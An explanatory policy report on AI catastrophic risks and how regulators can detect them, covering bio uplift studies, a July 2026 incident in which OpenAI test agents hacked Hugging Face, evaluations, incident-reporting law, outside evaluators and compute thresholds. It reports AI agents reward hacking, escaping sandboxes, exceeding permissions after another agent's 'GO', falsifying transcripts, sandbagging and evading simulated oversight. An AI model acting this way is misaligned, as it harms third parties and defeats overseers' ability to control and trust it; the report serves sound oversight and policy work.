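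An unnecessary filter annoys some legitimate scientists and may slow their work, but leaving out a needed one might help someone cause an epidemic. A company that considers the second mistake much worse will add the filter even if it thinks the danger is unlikely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices in Anthropic's own trials were noticeably better at planning how to acquire a weapon with AI's help. But earlier studies of such uplift were often tiny, with as few as eight to ten participants.

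#### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, with very different results. Zhang and colleagues studied computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, worked on longer problems either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

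Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although this comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

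The other study took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a list of supplies, but no instructions or human help.

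Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Results on smaller steps were more informative. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included the possibility of no benefit.

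The participants' chats help explain the gap between good answers and finished work. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for a DNA assembly task they often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to find the models less helpful.

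Together, the studies suggest that the AI models of 2025 greatly improved novices' ability to solve problems on a computer but helped them much less with completing laboratory tasks. The studies do not establish how much risk the far more capable models of December 2026 pose.

#### What still stands in an attacker's way

Participants in the laboratory study had all the equipment and supplies they needed. A real attacker would have to find equipment and obtain regulated materials without attracting attention. Some experts think these obstacles, along with the difficulty of the procedures, still stop most novices. This is the strongest argument that the danger is lower than good test scores suggest.

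The obstacles are lower for a trained biologist who already has a laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps such people work faster or gives newcomers abilities they lacked. Studies of novices cannot answer that question. Results from undergraduates working unaided for eight weeks are also weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in several years.

Specialised biological AI tools add to the uncertainty. These tools learn from biological data and can propose new proteins or whole genomes. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. In one study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many designs fail when scientists try to make them, so using the tools still takes laboratory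 skill. Developers are now connecting the tools to chat interfaces, which makes them easier for beginners to operate.

Chemical weapons have received less study. In an early experiment, researchers made small changes to a tool for designing less toxic molecules, and it then designed more toxic ones. The experiment produced only computer designs, and someone would still have to make the chemicals. Bengio and colleagues describe no biological or chemical attack that AI made possible. Governments may know more, since information about states' use of AI in this field is often secret.

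### Systems outside their developers' control

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Loss of control would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and an environment that gives it enough access to do damage.

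Until 2026 most of the evidence came from staged experiments. Researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models then switched off simulated oversight and gave false accounts of what they had done. Researchers told one model that certain files were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. Developers also found that some models could recognise when they were being tested. The experiments showed that models can behave this way, but the researchers had designed the situations to bring the behaviour out.

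Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. Agents could not yet work independently for long periods, because they failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The length of the tasks they could handle was doubling about every seven months.

#### The Hugging Face incident

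In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, chiefly one it never intended to release. The tests ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. The company had turned off safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

The problem had begun during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From May, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another in an internal software service, and some found ways to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were. Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had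 regained their message board and internet access.

Many agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents began to look for the answers online and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Over the weekend of 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face by combining login details found online with previously unknown software flaws.

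The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. An employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

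Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

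No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly blames *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted one another's goals. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real outside system, paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some others refused to take part. Many agents already had the correct answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores, but they had wrongly assumed that the test would also check how they reached it.

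Most of this account comes from the two companies. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the first messages in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

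Similar cases suggest that this was not an isolated event. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic reviewed its own tests afterwards and found three in which a Claude model had left its test environment and entered another organisation's systems. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident, it described another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

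Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There is still no reliable incident rate, because nobody knows how many test runs passed without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed.

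#### How far was this from a lasting loss of control?

The incident made part of the February judgement out of date. Agents kept a multi-stage operation going for days, replaced approaches that failed, and regained access after staff had unknowingly cut it off. Bengio and colleagues had described current agents as unable to do this kind of work reliably.

A sceptic can reasonably argue that the incident was a failure of ordinary security in an unusually dangerous test, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack, given them enormous computing power and removed the usual safeguards. The company later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. It also calculated that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

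The objection explains why the incident happened at OpenAI in July, but it has limits. The task did not include attacking other companies, and some agents continued after noting that they probably lacked permission. Developers also have to run tests like this to learn what a model can do. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and users may run them without any monitoring.

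The July incident was contained. The models were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could halt the tests and lock the main model away. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. For a lasting loss of control, a model would have to keep running somewhere its developer could not reach, with a steady supply of computing power, and either hide from the people trying to stop it or defeat their efforts. Neither company reports that the agents copied a model to outside computers. In tests on older models, agents could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers.

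Nobody knows how quickly models might acquire the missing abilities. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Monitoring caught it in July, but only after the agents had entered another company's servers.

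The evidence of actual harm is strongest for cyberattacks. The evidence on weapons comes mostly from tests, and people regained control in all the recorded loss-of-control incidents.

| Risk | Observed | Shown in tests | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real intrusions, and agents completed one without human direction | Models find unknown software flaws and weaknesses in cryptography now in use | AI will greatly increase total damage, or someone will turn the cryptographic weaknesses into a working attack |
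| Biological and chemical weapons | Bengio and colleagues describe no attack that AI made possible | With 2025 models, novices answered questions far better but completed little more laboratory work | AI will enable someone to make and use a weapon that they could not have made otherwise |
| Loss of control | Agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems before people stopped them | Models switch off simulated oversight and copy what they have been told are their own weights | A system will keep operating despite every practical effort to stop it |

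## How can a regulator detect a risk before it causes harm?

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in only after agents had entered its servers. To learn of a danger earlier, a regulator can use threat models, tests of a model's abilities, forecasts, reports of smaller incidents, warnings from employees and outside evaluators' findings. To see how much each can reveal, suppose a developer is about to release a coding model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the regulator wants to know whether people with no hacking experience could use it to break into company networks.

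### Threat modelling

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen. Analysts describe who might cause it, list what that person would have to do, and work out which steps stop such people today. They then ask whether the new AI model would remove one of those obstacles and what protection would remain.

Suppose the analysts consider a beginner who wants to lock a firm's files and demand a ransom. They conclude that beginners can already buy the ransomware but get lost inside an unfamiliar network. A model that only writes ransomware would then add little to the risk, while one that can guide a beginner from a receptionist's laptop to the main server would remove the biggest obstacle. The regulator now knows to test the coding model for that ability, but doesn't yet know whether the model has it.

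Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how detailed threat modelling can become. It lists specific pathways to catastrophe from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company also defends a chain of numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the threat modelling itself is sufficient.

That claim is hard to check, because analysts cannot list the dangers they failed to imagine. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) counts three threat models in Anthropic's report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. None of them covers a beginner who hacks with a model's help. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" and doubt many forecasts of catastrophe, write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology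 view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers build and test a model. A threat model of beginners with ransomware would also have missed the July break-in, which involved no beginner.

### Capability evaluations

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a specified, possibly dangerous task. The developer or regulator should write down which result would count as dangerous before running the test, because it is tempting to change the threshold after seeing the score. For the coding model, that result might be that a beginner with the model's help can take over a small company's network within a week.

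Testers then build tasks that simulate real conditions, such as a practice network with ordinary defences. They also have to *elicit* the model's full ability, because a low score may otherwise show only that they did not try very hard. This means giving the model good tools and plenty of computing time, and turning off the filters that would make it refuse. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for results from the "fully elicited" model.

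The model could first attack the practice network without human help. A better test of the regulator's question would randomly assign 100 beginners to attack the network, 50 with the model and the internet and 50 with only the internet. If 15 of those with the model broke in, compared with only 3 of those without it, the regulator would have good evidence that the model helps beginners carry out attacks.

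If none of the 50 people with the model succeed, the true success rate could still be 6%, because at that rate all 50 would fail about one time in twenty. With a 6% success rate, about 600 of 10,000 beginners who later tried the same thing would succeed. A regulator also cannot tell from the trial how many people will want to try, whether a real company's staff would notice them, or how well the finished product's filters would work.

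Tests also become less useful as models improve. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to measure progress. Anthropic still rates this risk as low, but with less confidence.

People can still disagree about whether a model has reached a stated danger level. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the same part of Anthropic's report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

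A test just before release also comes too late for dangers inside the company, where employees may have run the coding model as an agent for months. METR has called pre-release testing an inadequate framework since January 2025 (METR, *Updates*). In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of each model at release.

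### The evaluation gap and models that recognise tests

Some of the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and real use, has ordinary causes. Customers word their requests in ways that testers did not try, connect the model to other software and use it in longer sessions than testers did. In March, a hacker might discover a way of prompting the coding model that nobody knew in January.

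Another cause is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues found. A model may recognise a practice network by its invented company names or neatly arranged flaws. It may then behave well only during the test, or appear less capable than it is by underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test. Suppose inspectors estimate a 10% chance that the coding model would help obvious criminals in real use, and their test catches 90% of such models. A model that passes then has only about a 1% chance of being bad. If a bad model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches only 45% of bad models, and the chance that a model is bad despite passing rises to about 6%. If a bad model always recognises the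 test, the chance remains 10% after a pass.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and experts with the same results can disagree about them. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. These explanations would lead a regulator to opposite conclusions about whether to trust the newer models.

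One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the method's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the model will misbehave in 30 of every 100,000 messages, a typical prediction might be 20 or 45. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and serious attempts to break into a network may well be rarer than that. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur 5,000 times a day.

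### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an inspector may be tempted to use it as evidence. If the coding model fails to enter the practice network, its reasoning might show whether it was stuck or had noticed the test and chosen to fail.

Training can make this evidence unreliable. If the developer penalises the coding model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as looking up the answer to a test, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. An inspector who counted mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would report the same improvement in both cases.

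Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. An inspector could not have learned this from the reasoning alone.

An inspector can still learn from a model's reasoning. If the coding model writes that it is failing on purpose, that is strong evidence of a problem. Before taking the absence of suspicious statements as reassurance, however, the inspector needs to know whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the reasoning. The inspector should also compare the reasoning with the commands the model ran.

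Those records need protection too. Some of the agents in the July break-in falsified their own transcripts, according to LawAI. In October METR warned that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A regulator can only test a model that already exists, but it may need two years to hire specialists or write a standard. Forecasts and scenarios can help it prepare earlier. A *forecast* estimates how likely something is to happen by a certain date. A *scenario* describes a possible future in enough detail to plan for it, and doesn't need a probability.

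For their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues used new scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider several paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off if developers run short of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

The regulator can ask what beginners could do with a coding model in each scenario. If progress levels off, this year's practice network will remain a useful test for some time. If progress continues, models will need less help from the person using them, and the regulator should prepare harder tests now. If progress accelerates, a new model might make a test obsolete before the regulator finishes building it. The regulator cannot learn from these scenarios what the coding model can do today.

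Extrapolating a trend gives a more precise answer, but that answer depends heavily on which years are included. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that models can handle. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, every four months from 2024, and every three months in data from 2025 alone. If models can handle a one-hour task now, in a year they would handle tasks of about three hours at the slowest rate, eight hours at the middle rate and sixteen at the fastest. METR warns that extrapolating from short periods is unreliable.

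Experts also misjudge AI's progress in particular fields. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its progress is. A regulator with a sound forecast about AI in general could likewise be wrong about hacking.

### How a definition decides what a regulator hears

Reports of small failures can warn of larger ones. Airlines report *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, so that others can fix the fault before it causes a crash. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done, referring to cases like the July break-in (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

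Suppose the coding model escapes its test environment in April and probes a stranger's server, but staff stop it before it gets in. After the model is released, a teenager uses it to enter a manufacturer's network and copy design files, without damaging anything. The regulator would want to hear about both, but whether it does depends largely on how the law defines an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office. LawAI points out that the Act defines the term only for AI systems, not the models inside them. Lawmakers originally wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose. They added rules for models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition.

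That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would probably exclude the stolen design files and certainly exclude the failed attempt in April. It would even have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face.

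#### Does later guidance close the gap?

The European Commission has answered part of this criticism. Its guidelines on general-purpose models extend the term "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must report when their model leads to such a breach, directly or indirectly. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because one of the guidelines' examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

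The theft of the design files would therefore probably count, if the Commission considered it serious enough. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and says it will follow its own interpretation. The guidelines do not clearly cover near misses such as the April escape, or other dangers such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon before anyone has used one.

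The last open question is whether the duty to report covers models that a developer keeps for itself, since the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. An unreleased model carried out most of the July break-in, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. LawAI thinks their involvement gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report on the whole incident than it would have had if the unreleased model had acted alone.

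OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' login details. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the May incident.

#### Reporting events before anyone is hurt

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a similar weakness. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred or, for catastrophic risks, very large financial damage. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and a developer can seldom judge with confidence whether it does.

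LawAI proposes that developers report events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. The regulator would then learn of the April escape. Developers would also report near misses that they consider important to public safety.

A broad definition of a reportable incident could give a small agency more reports than it can handle. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by frontier models. An agency that received all of these could easily overlook a serious one. It would need staff to sort the reports, and probably a short form for minor events and a full investigation for serious ones.

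Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, but the search missed some records, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found a fourth case, from January, only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access.

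LawAI therefore recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot benefit from failing to look. It also suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a problem can be protected from sanctions. This protection would need limits, because a careless company might report its failures to avoid punishment for them.

### Warnings from employees

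Employees may know things that forms don't cover. An engineer at the company that developed the coding model might know that testers gave the model too little computing time, or that a manager left an alarming result out of the report. A *whistleblower channel* lets such a person tell the authorities without losing their job.

In an explainer for technical staff, LawAI notes that SB 53 and other California laws protect some disclosures, and it advises staff to consult a lawyer before making one. It adds that employees can press their company to share detailed results with the state, hand over the data behind its risk summaries, and set up a process for certifying that its reports are accurate. LawAI thinks employees have bargaining power because their skills are scarce.

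A warning is most useful when it includes something the regulator can check. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". That judgement may well be sincere and informed, but it doesn't give a regulator a test to repeat, whereas a copy of the coding model's missing test result would. Employees' silence is weak evidence that a model is safe, because they may fear for their careers, hold shares in the company or not know that the model can guide a beginner through a network.

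### Outside evaluators

Developers produce most of the evidence described so far, and they have a commercial interest in reassuring results. An outside evaluator can repeat the tests, look for missing evidence and question the conclusions. The value of this review depends on what the evaluator can see and may publish.

#### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it weak, as METR did in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was right, but they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

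The reason a model is safe matters because limited capabilities protect people only temporarily. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, that offers less assurance about each more capable successor. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An outsider with only the published report would also have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring, because it looked weaker in examples that the reviewers read but Anthropic withheld from the public version.

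Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's check.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found some of Anthropic's conclusions overconfident, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

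#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators with deep access can examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI (2026) followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations.

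| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate for the company | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like access for METR, with company equipment and workspace; less for other evaluators | Access within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports; more limited rights for other evaluators | Evaluators publish independently |
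| Company's control over the text | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic appear to give better access than OpenAI's terms, since an evaluator with a fixed scope may never see evidence that would lead it to ask a new question. OpenAI admitted more organisations, which makes it more likely that one will notice another's mistake. For the coding model, evaluators on either set of terms might be able to rerun the practice-network test with their own prompts. Those with employee-like access could also look for failed tests and see how the company's staff had used the model.

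There is already some evidence that outsiders find weaknesses that companies miss. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. But evaluators with deep access become targets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in the year, although it worked only for public models and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

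Redactions can still keep the public from checking an evaluator's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe them. By contrast, in its pilot study of four companies earlier that year, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

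Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers cannot tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and other developers cannot try out the methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

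Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points to METR's admission that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

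METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but the objection about power still stands. If METR found that the coding model could guide beginners through a company's network, it could publish a warning but not delay the release.

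## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A law that requires tests, incident reports or outside evaluators has to define who must comply. Lawmakers usually want to cover a few powerful models without burdening every firm that builds a chatbot. They can base coverage on the computing used to build a model, what the model can do in tests, the company's size or spending, or how people use the product. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after California passed its frontier law, SB 53, still lists the choice of companies among the law's open design questions.

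| Line drawn by | What the regulator measures | Whom it catches wrongly | Whom it misses | How a firm could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Large models with few users or dangerous abilities | Efficient models and specialised ones | Stop just below the line |
| Tested capability | Results on specified dangerous tasks | Models that do well in tests but help little in practice | Models with dangers nobody tested for | Test half-heartedly |
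| Company size or spending | Revenue or research budget | Rich firms with harmless models | Small teams with powerful models | Move the work to another company |
| Use | Purpose, setting and number of users | Minor tools in sensitive fields | Criminal misuse and accidents before release | Forbid the regulated use on paper only |

### Training compute

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute of pre-training:

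operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (36 followed by 24 zeros). That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in American laws such as SB 53. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. A model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens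 needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds even though it trained on twice as much text.

A regulator can check the compute a developer reports against records of its chips and their running time. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days, so the records would expose a large understatement. The public cannot run this check, because companies know how much compute they used but rarely publish it, as Ritchie (2026) complains in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

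### Why compute has become a weaker guide to ability

The formula covers only pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's ability from the reinforcement learning that follows. The same limitation applies to a related measure, *pretraining loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better after pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits on how far they advance. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

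Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gap in scores is wider between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 with losses of about 0.904 and 0.902, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored 137, lower than o3. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test settings, so only comparisons between models from the same company are very informative.

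A law can also count the operations used in later training, as SB 53 does. This closes part of the gap, but the total still doesn't show how well the developer used those operations.

The count of training compute excludes the computing done when a model is used. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce one token, so the model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹³ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If its owner lets it reason for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but its training compute stays the same.

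#### Most Claude models fall below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers later training as well as pre-training, so a more complete count would not put these models above 10²⁶ operations.

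If the rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the year's Claude models are exempt, including some that were at the frontier. Anthropic may still have duties for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, which a commenter replying to backslashN guesses exceeded that threshold. The company would then have no duties for a slightly weaker model that it trained with less compute.

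A fixed compute threshold also stops covering models of a given ability as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for that ability falls by two thirds each year. A developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, below the American threshold, and with about 7.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the European one.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵.

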